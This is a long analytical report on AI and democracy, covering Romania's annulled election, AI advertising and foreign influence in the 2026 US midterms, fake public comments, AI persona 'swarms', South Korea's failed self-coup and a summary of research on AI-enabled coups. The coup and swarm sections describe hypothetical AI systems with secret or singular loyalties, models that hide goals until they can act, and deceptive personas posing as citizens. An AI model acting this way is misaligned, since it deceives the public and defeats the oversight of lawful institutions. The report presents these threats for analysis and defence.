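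But the same court had confirmed the first round four days earlier. Lasconi, who had no reason to protect Georgescu, suggested that the ruling was meant to help Ciolacu's party back into the race. Critics from across the political spectrum objected particularly to the lack of transparency, according to ODIHR's *Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), the final report of the European election observers. The authorities then barred Georgescu from the rerun.

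The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, concluded in *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate elections* (2025) that a court may annul an election only under certain conditions and with several safeguards. It did not judge the Romanian ruling itself. The important requirement here concerns evidence. According to the summary in Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026), classified intelligence should not be the only basis for an annulment, and the public should be able to understand why its votes no longer count.

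Romania has been slow to provide that explanation. Dan promised a full report when he won in May 2025, and by 3 December 2026 he had changed or abandoned at least six deadlines for it. His office has acknowledged that the court's evidence was incomplete when it ruled. In late November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the election because of undeclared spending, unlabelled advertising and the manipulation of social media, not because of Russian influence, as HotNews.ro's *Nicușor Dan* reports. He still believes that Russia interfered, and he accepted that nobody could have fully analysed the social media campaign in 24 hours.

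Florența later identified four companies with links to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the election, but investigators have not published a full account of who directed what. Prosecutors have sent Peșchir to trial, accused of bribing voters with $290,226, according to 24 Chasa's *Пращат на съд румънския бизнесмен, финансирал кампанията на Джорджеску в Tik Tok*. He says he enjoyed giving money to TikTok creators and also happened to support Georgescu, according to Observator News' *A reuşit "Regele TikTokului" din România să influenţeze alegerile prezidenţiale din 2024*. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024 and had not finished it almost two years later.

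Georgescu is also on trial. Prosecutors accuse him of complicity in a plan to turn protests violent just after the annulment, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*. The trial is not about the TikTok campaign, and the court has not yet reached a verdict. If the prosecutors are right, Georgescu was more dangerous than he appeared when the Constitutional Court annulled the election, but that court could not have based its ruling on events that had not happened yet.

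The annulment's damage to trust has lasted much longer than the delay it caused. The political scientist Sergiu Mișcoiu told Adevărul that Romanians already distrusted parties and the government, and that the annulment spread that distrust to the Constitutional Court and the election authorities, which people had previously seen as impartial. The ruling stopped one campaign but did not discourage the TikTok tactics, which Parvu says other parties have started copying.

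On balance, the court had good reasons for finding the campaign unlawful, but weak ones for its claims about how the campaign had affected voters' choices. A smaller remedy was available on 20 November, four days before the vote, when the electoral bureau ordered the removal of unlabelled Georgescu material. TikTok confirmed that it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the intelligence service found them still available there on election day. Enforcing that order would have damaged trust far less than cancelling an election.

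Better AI would probably make a similar case harder to prove, and a court would still have only days to decide it. Investigators found this campaign through instructions on Telegram, gifts to influencers, and thousands of email addresses built on the same two surnames. A campaign that used AI to write varied comments and run its own accounts would need fewer helpers and leave fewer of these traces.

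### AI advertisements in the American midterms

The United States was a more direct test of AI in an election, at least by volume. Campaigns and their supporters spent about $50,000 on AI-made advertisements in 2024 and more than $187 million before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans.

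The Democrats won by a landslide. Their candidate for the Senate in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, won despite an advertisement that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". James Talarico won in Texas despite another that showed him drawing on a Bible with a crayon.

Many of the advertisements were too absurd to believe. One showed El-Sayed and his allies inside a Trojan horse. Ryan Leverenz, a programmer in Dallas, told KPBS that he remembered thinking such advertisements were clearly fake but could not remember what was in them. He took the use of AI as a sign that the people behind an advertisement didn't care about it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI advertisements from ordinary ones.

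The result doesn't show whether the advertisements had an effect. Nearly all the money backed Republicans, in a year when polls already predicted their defeat. The advertisements might have raised or lowered the Republican vote by a point, and the Democrats would still have won easily. In the Texas primary, Ken Paxton's side used an AI video of his Republican rival dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His win doesn't show that the video worked, because he might have won without it.

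The advertisements were also a weak test of superhuman persuasion. Campaigns used AI to make pictures quickly and cheaply, whereas in the experiments AI beat expert humans by making many relevant claims in long conversations.

### Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations

Foreign governments struggled even more to find an audience. American intelligence agencies detected attempts by Russia, Iran and others to sway voters but judged them minimal overall. The expected surge around election day did not happen, and reporters found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered the count.

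Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, was the largest by number of posts. In early October it targeted the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections at once. The security firm Alethea counted more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts on X, boosted by more than 1,000 automated accounts. Another firm, Graphika, studied three groups of accounts linked to China and found that most of their attention came from within their own circles. Post counts measure how much an operation published, and a post seen only by other fake accounts has no effect on an election.

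The Iranian operation instead tried to reach the readers of existing outlets. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. They placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. This is a better method than posting through fake accounts, since the outlets already had readers and some credibility. However, the articles reveal more about Iran's foreign policy aims than about the midterms, since most were about relations between the United States and Iran, and they became more frequent after war broke out between the two countries in February.

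### From reach to votes

Chatbot use is closer to the successful experiments, because users have chosen to have a conversation. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had asked a chatbot for information about the election. Those who ask political questions mostly want facts, such as the date of the election, and not advice on how to vote.

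Suppose that a tenth of this 8 per cent have a conversation that pushes them towards one candidate. Suppose also that it moves their agreement by 10 points, and that 40 per cent of the change lasts until polling day, which is about what the experiments found after a month. The average shift across all adults is then:

0.08 × 0.10 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.032 points

A change in agreement doesn't always change a vote. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 may still vote for the same candidate, and someone who moves from 45 to 55 may stay at home. As an upper estimate, the table assumes that each one-point change in average agreement makes one voter in 100 switch sides in a two-candidate race with a million voters. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

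| Share of voters who have a persuasive conversation | Average lasting shift (points) | Largest lead it could overturn (votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (a tenth of chatbot users) | 0.032 | 640 |
| 8% (all of them) | 0.32 | 6,400 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 40,000 |

Even the shift in the first row could change the result of an extremely close race. In Romania, Ciolacu would have overtaken Lasconi if 1,371 of her voters had switched to him. That is about 0.015 per cent of everyone who voted, or half that shift. But nobody could have known beforehand that the gap would be so small, so an attacker could not have relied on such a small shift to change the result. Even on these generous assumptions, an attacker would need to reach about a quarter of the voters to be fairly confident of overturning a lead of two percentage points.

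The shifts would be two and a half times as large if the conversations took place the day before the vote and none of the effect had worn off. However, the American experiment changed support for real presidential candidates by well below 10 points, and rival chatbots could push voters in opposite directions.

### Why the election was quiet

Many experts think the main limit on influence operations is how many people they reach. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations fail to reach many people, although they can do more when influencers or politicians share their material. Romania fits this view well. Georgescu's campaign had fake accounts, but it also had real volunteers and paid influencers with their own followers. The Russian and Chinese operations of 2026 seem to have had few volunteers or influencers of this kind.

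Others suspect that some of the effects were hidden. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warns that officials may have stopped some operations quietly and that investigators may discover others much later. Messages in private chats are especially hard to track. Social media companies also hold most of the data that outsiders would need to check. This is a fair warning about small effects, which a landslide would hide in any case. It is less convincing for large ones, because the result was close to what many polls had predicted, and a big hidden push should have moved the result away from them. (It could have moved the polls too, but then it would have had to reach a great many people without anyone noticing.)

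A third view, held by Saifuddin, is that a slow loss of trust in evidence is a bigger threat than changed votes. Once people know that AI can produce convincing fakes, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake, and voters may stop believing genuine evidence.

The evidence for it is suggestive but indirect. Saifuddin cites his own research on deepfakes in several countries, though CNA gives no figures from it. In a survey by the University of California San Diego, about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans. They were worried about being fooled by fakes, but did not say they had dismissed anything real. Some suspicion is also sensible when a campaign is full of invented videos.

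The technical evidence at least shows that voters can't easily settle the matter themselves. In tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, every AI tool produced convincing false election content, such as a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the content was authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, Ahmed reports. The chatbots did no better in a follow-up after a Californian law began requiring companies to offer detection tools. It would therefore be hard to use a chatbot to refute a politician who falsely called a real video fake. But the tests used only fakes, so they don't measure how often chatbots or voters reject genuine recordings.

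## Fake public comments and AI accounts posing as citizens

Between elections, officials learn what people want partly from letters, emails and formal consultations. These are much easier to fake than votes, because most offices accept messages from anyone who types in a name and address. The largest known case of such fakery happened five years before ChatGPT was released.

### The 2017 consultation on net neutrality

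In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake and traced most of the fake comments to two sources, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021).

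| Who submitted them | Position on repeal | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband for America, an industry group | For | 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against | 7.7 million |
| Unidentified | Against | 1.6 million |

The teenager, a college student, used a simple script. Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. It hired six lead generators, which collect contact details for marketers, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). These firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reports that nearly all of them made up the responses, using names and addresses they already had. One copied details stolen in a data breach.

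The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, more than three years before James published her findings on the fraud. She found no evidence that the broadband companies had known directly about it, though she said the organisers had ignored warning signs. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, and that three more agreed in 2023 to pay a total of $615,000. Some of the firms had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced another million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

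The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome. Slightly more of them opposed the repeal than supported it, and in internal documents the industry described its aim as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover", which suggests he already agreed with it. The harm to the consultation itself was clearer, since only about one comment in five was genuine.

### Why officials rely on letters

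American federal agencies must consider public comments. Fake comments are a risk when an agency treats the number of comments as evidence of what the public thinks. An agency that read comments only for new facts and arguments would lose little from a million copies of the same letter, apart from the time spent sorting them.

Officials have good reason to pay attention to letters. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner explain in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) that polls include many people who have barely thought about an issue, while letters help legislators find the people who care most. Writing a letter takes effort, so it shows that the subject matters to the sender. A letter that takes ten seconds to produce is much weaker evidence of that, even if the sender is real.

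Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators could spot AI-written letters, in a field experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They gave these letters as examples to GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, which wrote new ones on the same subjects. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, four or five each, and compared how often the legislators replied to the student-written and AI-written letters.

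Politicians replied to 17.3 per cent of the human letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health care. The AI letters did slightly better on education, though that could be chance, and their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the other three issues.

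A reply doesn't show that a legislator believed the letter or changed a vote because of it. Students rather than constituents wrote the human letters, so both sets were fake. The experiment does show that a weak model could already write such letters about as well as a student, and without needing rest. GPT-3 also made mistakes that gave it away, such as introducing "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father, but current models rarely do.

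The fake comments in 2017 were easy to recognise because only 6 per cent of all comments were unique, and seven messages made up 38 per cent of the total. A campaign could use AI to make every comment different.

### The campaign against air-quality rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules that would have added fees to new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

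The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most items before it attract a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company.

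It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, says it did not, although the company offers AI-written messages to other clients. He would not explain how the company produced the emails, citing confidentiality agreements.

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails to check whether the senders were real. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who learn that someone has used their name have more reason to reply.

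The emails were suspicious in other ways. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick email address. One message thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Clevinger suggested that the people who denied sending emails might have forgotten doing so. He also said that the company had contacted more than half a million people. If so, only about 4 per cent of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages. A mixture of real and unauthorised emails would fit all this evidence.

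The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, so two changed votes would have reversed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink claimed that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", but he did so in a sponsored article advertising his own work.

The emails were also only one part of the opposition. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a fierce campaign by a coalition that included the gas company. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, according to Klink, and one board member objected that they would make appliances more expensive. The emails may have tipped a close vote, but nobody has shown that they did. That would take evidence that particular members had planned to vote the other way until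 the emails arrived.

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area needed far fewer messages. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters to the regional air regulator came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for the campaign. Ten supposed senders told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had not written the letters under their names, and the council denied using AI. The regulator's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Again, nobody has proved that the letters caused the delay, but 85 letters can look like widespread local opposition where few people normally comment.

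California responded with SB 1159, which was enacted on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law prohibits people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, and it no longer requires agencies to treat messages from bots as if people had sent them. People can still use a chatbot to improve a letter, provided they don't send more than an ordinary person would, as the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) explains.

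Two civil liberties groups objected that the bill would make participation harder without doing much about fraud, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They have a point about fraud, because the ban covers deception that uses AI, and most of the 2017 comments needed only a list of names and a script. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

### The argument that AI swarms threaten democracy

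A fake comment campaign ends when the consultation closes. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could keep up a similar deception for years. The paper, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that pursue a shared goal with little human supervision. Its argument has four main premises.

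1. **Persistent personas.** Each agent keeps an identity and remembers its past conversations. It could spend months in a neighbourhood group talking about buses and football before it mentioned an election, by which time the other members would feel they knew it.
2. **Coordination.** One operator could run thousands of personas that push the same idea in different words and at different times of day. Platforms usually find fake networks because the accounts behave too similarly, so this variety would remove the main clue.
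3. **Adaptation.** The agents could try many versions of a message, see which ones people respond to, and spread the best. Human operators can do this too, but much more slowly.
4. **Synthetic consensus.** People judge what is true or normal partly by what others seem to think. If dozens of apparently unconnected people agree, their view carries more weight than the same claim from one advertiser.

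A crowd's judgement is reliable only if its members make different mistakes. If 1,000 people make independent errors, averaging their answers cancels out most of the errors. But if each pair's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is only about as reliable as that of ten independent people. A thousand AI personas run by one operator add no independent judgement.

Schroeder and colleagues think swarms of AI accounts could also harass journalists and officials until they withdrew from public life, or spread doubt about courts and election authorities until the public accepted a postponed election. They say these harms may happen under certain conditions, such as when platforms reward engagement without checking whether it is authentic.

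The parts of the argument are better supported than the whole. AI can write persuasive text, and researchers have built agents that remember, plan and communicate with one another. Campaigns used deepfakes in several elections in 2024. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently to get them into language models' training data. But none of this shows that an AI swarm has joined a community, won its trust and changed its politics.

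One of the paper's examples suggests how hard that might be. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI removes these limits. That may be true, but the foreign operations of 2026 used automated accounts and still struggled to find an audience. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether personas can join groups that already have an audience.

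*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the argument to Africa, suggests that operators could combine names, accents, religious symbols and political memories to make a persona seem like a member of a particular community. It cites simulations by Olejnik and colleagues as a sign that coordinated campaigns could look spontaneous. Simulations can show that agents are able to coordinate, but not that real people would trust them. In October 2026, the paper still described the infiltration of online communities as a plausible scenario.

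AI's superhuman advantage would be the number of personas one operator could run and how quickly they could learn what works, since passing as a neighbour doesn't require superhuman writing. Each persona could also hold the kind of long private conversation in which AI has out-persuaded experts.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people might adapt by moving to smaller groups or relying more on established news outlets, and that platforms would lose money if users left in disgust. They also point out that some operators would be happy to get caught, because people who know about swarms may start to accuse real opponents of being bots.

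### Remedies and their costs

Checking senders after they comment works badly, as only five of the 172 people contacted replied. Both Californian air regulators have considered replacing email with a web portal that could check senders before accepting their comments. In her 2021 report on the net neutrality comments, James recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block software, as a minimum. She also wanted firms to identify themselves when they submit comments on behalf of others, which would have almost no effect on ordinary citizens' privacy.

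**Proof of personhood** goes further by showing that a real, unique person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who it is. This would have stopped the lead generators, who had plenty of real names but not the people themselves. However, Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch hijackers. Even then, someone could rent out their verified account, and the check would not show who had written the comment.

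Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small fees for social media. If the FCC had charged $1 a comment in 2017, the industry's campaign would have cost about three times as much, and the student would have needed $7.7 million. But a fee for commenting on a public rule would also deter poor people, and a rich industry could still pay it.

**Provenance records** show where a piece of content came from and whether AI made or changed it. California now requires AI companies to build these records into images, video and audio where feasible, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The rule doesn't cover text, so it does little about fake letters.

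Software that tries to recognise AI writing is a poor way to identify fake comments. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner reported that detectors could be close to 90 per cent accurate. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 letters, of which AI wrote 100, and its detector is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds. It will flag 90 of the AI letters and 90 that people wrote themselves, so half of its flags will be wrong. Some of the AI letters will also be from real people who wanted help with their English.

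Looking for suspicious patterns of activity can also produce false alarms. In 2017 the FCC's comment site went down after the comedian John Oliver discussed net neutrality on television, and the agency's chief information officer blamed a cyberattack. Its inspector general later found that the likely cause was many people trying to comment, as Route Fifty recounts.

**Random samples** avoid most of these problems, because officials choose whom to ask and flooding an inbox doesn't change the result. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate public support to within about 3 percentage points. *How AI Threatens Democracy* described polls in 2023 as mostly immune to AI-generated content, "at least for now". Online surveys that anyone can join are the most vulnerable, since AI personas could join them too.

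Random sampling gives a tenant who would lose her home under a new rule no better chance of being consulted than someone who has never heard of it. Polls also miss how strongly people feel and what specialists know. Kreps and Kriner suggest more town meetings as well, but these favour people with a free evening and a way to get there. It is probably most sensible to measure opinion with random samples and use open comments to collect facts and arguments. A fake comment with a good argument would then do little harm, and submitting it a million times would give it no extra weight.

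### How AI could help officials hear more people

AI also makes it easier for real people to take part. Someone who struggles with English, or works two jobs, can use it to write a clear letter about a rule that affects them. In Britain, Objector.ai helps residents find grounds for objecting to planning applications and writes the objections for them. These objections could overwhelm planning offices, but the service also gives residents some of the help that developers get from paid consultants.

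Officials could use AI to sort comments by argument, so that staff could find an unusual point among thousands of repeated ones. Staff would still need to check the AI's work, because a poor summary could leave out the views of people who rarely write in.

The experimental evidence is mostly about legislators' replies to constituents. Kreps and Maurice Jakesch found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making these replies more personal, according to The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress*. That is useful for an office that can't keep up with its post. But the finding doesn't show that legislators learned more about what their constituents wanted, and a constituent could get a warm, detailed reply to a letter that nobody in the office had read.

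## South Korea's failed martial law and the prospect of AI-assisted coups

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers and police against parliament. This was a self-coup, an attempt by an elected leader to take unlawful power while in office. A leader who attempts one needs people to carry out the orders, and enough of the soldiers and police held back that Yoon's attempt failed within hours. AI played no known part in it, but software could one day do the jobs of several people who obstructed him.

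### The night of 3 December 2024

South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or similar emergency, but he must lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demand it. Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, had repeatedly tried to impeach officials, and had cut his budget. To keep martial law in force, he had to stop 151 members from meeting and voting.

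President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27. Troops and police went to seal off the National Assembly, and prosecutors later accused him of ordering the arrest of its speaker and the leaders of both main parties (Koo, *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*). Other troops had orders to seize the election commission's servers. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officials responded.

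| Official | Order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let military helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times, because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose |
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told his troops to wait on the far side of the river |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Search the election commission and seize its servers | Objected that this was illegal |
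| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, a military lawyer | Help set up a joint command room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal, and her corps sent no troops |
| Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief | Arrest lawmakers and locate people on a list | Sent police to the Assembly, but did not make the arrests or trace the people |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Help troops arrest the people on the list | Did not carry it out |

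The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* recounts that lawmakers and citizens had barricaded the entrances. At 01:02 the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Soldiers had broken windows and furniture but had not fired at citizens.

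The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years. Yoon appealed, as did the prosecutors, who had wanted the death penalty. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), published on 4 December, still gives the life sentence as the latest outcome in the insurrection case. The 23-year sentence is for a separate crime, sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

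### Why the attempt failed

Human reluctance gave lawmakers more time to vote. If the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier, the soldiers would have had about two hours to stop the vote instead of 82 minutes. The motion passed with 190 votes, 39 more than it needed, so it did not depend on a few latecomers. But nobody knows how many of the 190 members would have got past soldiers already in position.

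The soldiers who did arrive still had well over an hour, so the delay can't be the whole explanation. The crowd and the barricades slowed them down. The constitution also gave lawmakers a quick way to end the emergency, so they knew what to do once inside.

The plan was also not very sophisticated, as the criminal court noted when explaining why it had not imposed the death penalty. The court also noted efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force. Won credits the soldiers with avoiding violence, and their restraint mattered, but the court's finding suggests that some of the restraint came from those running the operation. A more ruthless president with hand-picked commanders might have got further, even without new technology.

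Many people also obeyed, and other army corps sent troops. Cho Ji-ho, who partly refused, was still sentenced to 12 years in prison because he had helped to surround the Assembly. In January 2025, a month after the failed coup, the Presidential Security Service blocked investigators who came to arrest Yoon. The Seoul High Court later said he had treated these guards like private forces (Song, 2026, *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years*). It also ruled that officials don't have to follow unlawful instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*).

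If AI had been doing some of these jobs on the night, whether it helped or hindered Yoon would have depended on whose orders it followed. Kim Moon-sang held up the helicopters because he couldn't find out what they were for. An automated system that required a stated purpose might have done the same, but one that prioritised military flights would have cleared them in seconds. The police chief would not trace the people on Yoon's list, but a good enough surveillance system could have found them without him.

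### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, focuses on AI that is superhuman at the tasks most useful for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. It identifies three risk factors.

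The most direct route to a coup is singular loyalty, where AI systems obey one leader instead of the law. This makes a coup possible only if AI can replace soldiers or officials, the state actually replaces them, and the systems put the leader's orders first. A sensible army would try to prevent the third condition, but a head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so a demand for obedience can look proper. Forethought describes a hypothetical case in which designers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, and nobody notices the gap until the president gives an unlawful order.

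To replace soldiers in a coup, AI would need machines that can hold a building against a crowd without human help, and no army has these in large numbers. Forethought says that current military AI is designed to follow instructions, while its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. But a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened. AI could also replace government officials, which wouldn't require robots. A president could use it to search for grounds to prosecute opponents, a job that human officials might refuse or reveal to the press.

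Secret loyalty is harder to detect because an AI system would appear to serve an army or a ministry while serving someone else. Forethought is most worried about the head of a leading AI company, who could tell the AI systems that write the company's code to build a hidden allegiance into the next model. That model could pass the allegiance on to its successors, until one of them controlled military equipment. This could happen only if employees did not notice the loyalty being inserted, auditors missed it, and an important institution adopted the system.

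Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025 Forethought judged that this kind of deception was still basic, easy to discover and technically difficult to produce. It expects this to change as AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would be watching. Detection will improve as well, so it isn't clear whether concealment or detection will gain more. The danger is greatest if one company gets so far ahead that no outsider can check its work.

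The third factor is exclusive access. A few people with far better AI than anyone else's could use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or build weapons in secret, even if no army or ministry had installed AI. This requires AI to be superhuman at those tasks, access to stay limited to a few people, and everyone else to be too far behind to respond.

A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and they restrict some of the most capable ones. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior American officials on it. It is sensible to restrict a model that is good at finding security flaws, and Forethought itself recommends giving such models first to the people who protect critical systems. But this also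 leaves a few companies and officials with abilities that courts, legislatures and opposition parties lack.

The three factors reinforce one another. A company chief with obedient AI staff could use them to create secret loyalties, and exclusive access would help to hide the result. But each factor needs several things to go wrong in turn, and the coups that Forethought describes are hypothetical, so this part of the case is much weaker than the historical part. Leaders have always needed other people's cooperation, and South Korea's president didn't get enough of it when he declared martial law.

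### Twenty units and one AI

A simple calculation shows why replacing people could matter so much. Suppose a plan fails unless 20 separate units all do their part, and each unit obeys with probability 0.9. If the units decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Suppose a coup plan needs 20 units to obey, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them obey is only about 12 per cent. But if all 20 units run the same AI and receive the same order, they may all make the same decision, and that chance could be as high as 90 per cent.

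The same correlation can protect a country if the AI reliably refuses unlawful orders. A different plan might need only one willing unit out of 20, where each unit obeys with probability 0.1. If the units are human and decide independently, the leader can keep asking until one agrees, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If all 20 run the same AI, they all make the same decision, and the chance falls to 10 per cent.

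| What the plan needs | Chance that a unit obeys | Independent human units | Units running the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 units | 90% | 12% | 90% |
| Any one of the 20 | 10% | 88% | 10% |

Real units fall between these extremes. Soldiers watch what others do, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. Copies of an AI might also decide differently if they had different information.

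The AI also has to keep refusing when a leader repeats an order with new justifications. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications for their orders. If a leader could try 20 different justifications, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be back to 88 per cent. A human colonel would remember earlier attempts and grow suspicious, but an AI system that treats each request as new would need a record of earlier orders and a way to alert somebody outside the chain of command.

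### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits on military AI. The Pentagon had been using versions of Anthropic's Claude built for national security work since March 2025. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

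Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions. It objected to surveillance partly because it believed existing law was not written with AI in mind, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule out abuse. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, and AI could combine them into a profile of every citizen.

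The department argued that the government, not a supplier, decides how the armed forces operate. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also feared that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation.

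The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* puts the objection well. It argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or change a vital technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. Anthropic's executives are unelected, and some of Forethought's own warnings are about AI companies whose leaders have too much power.

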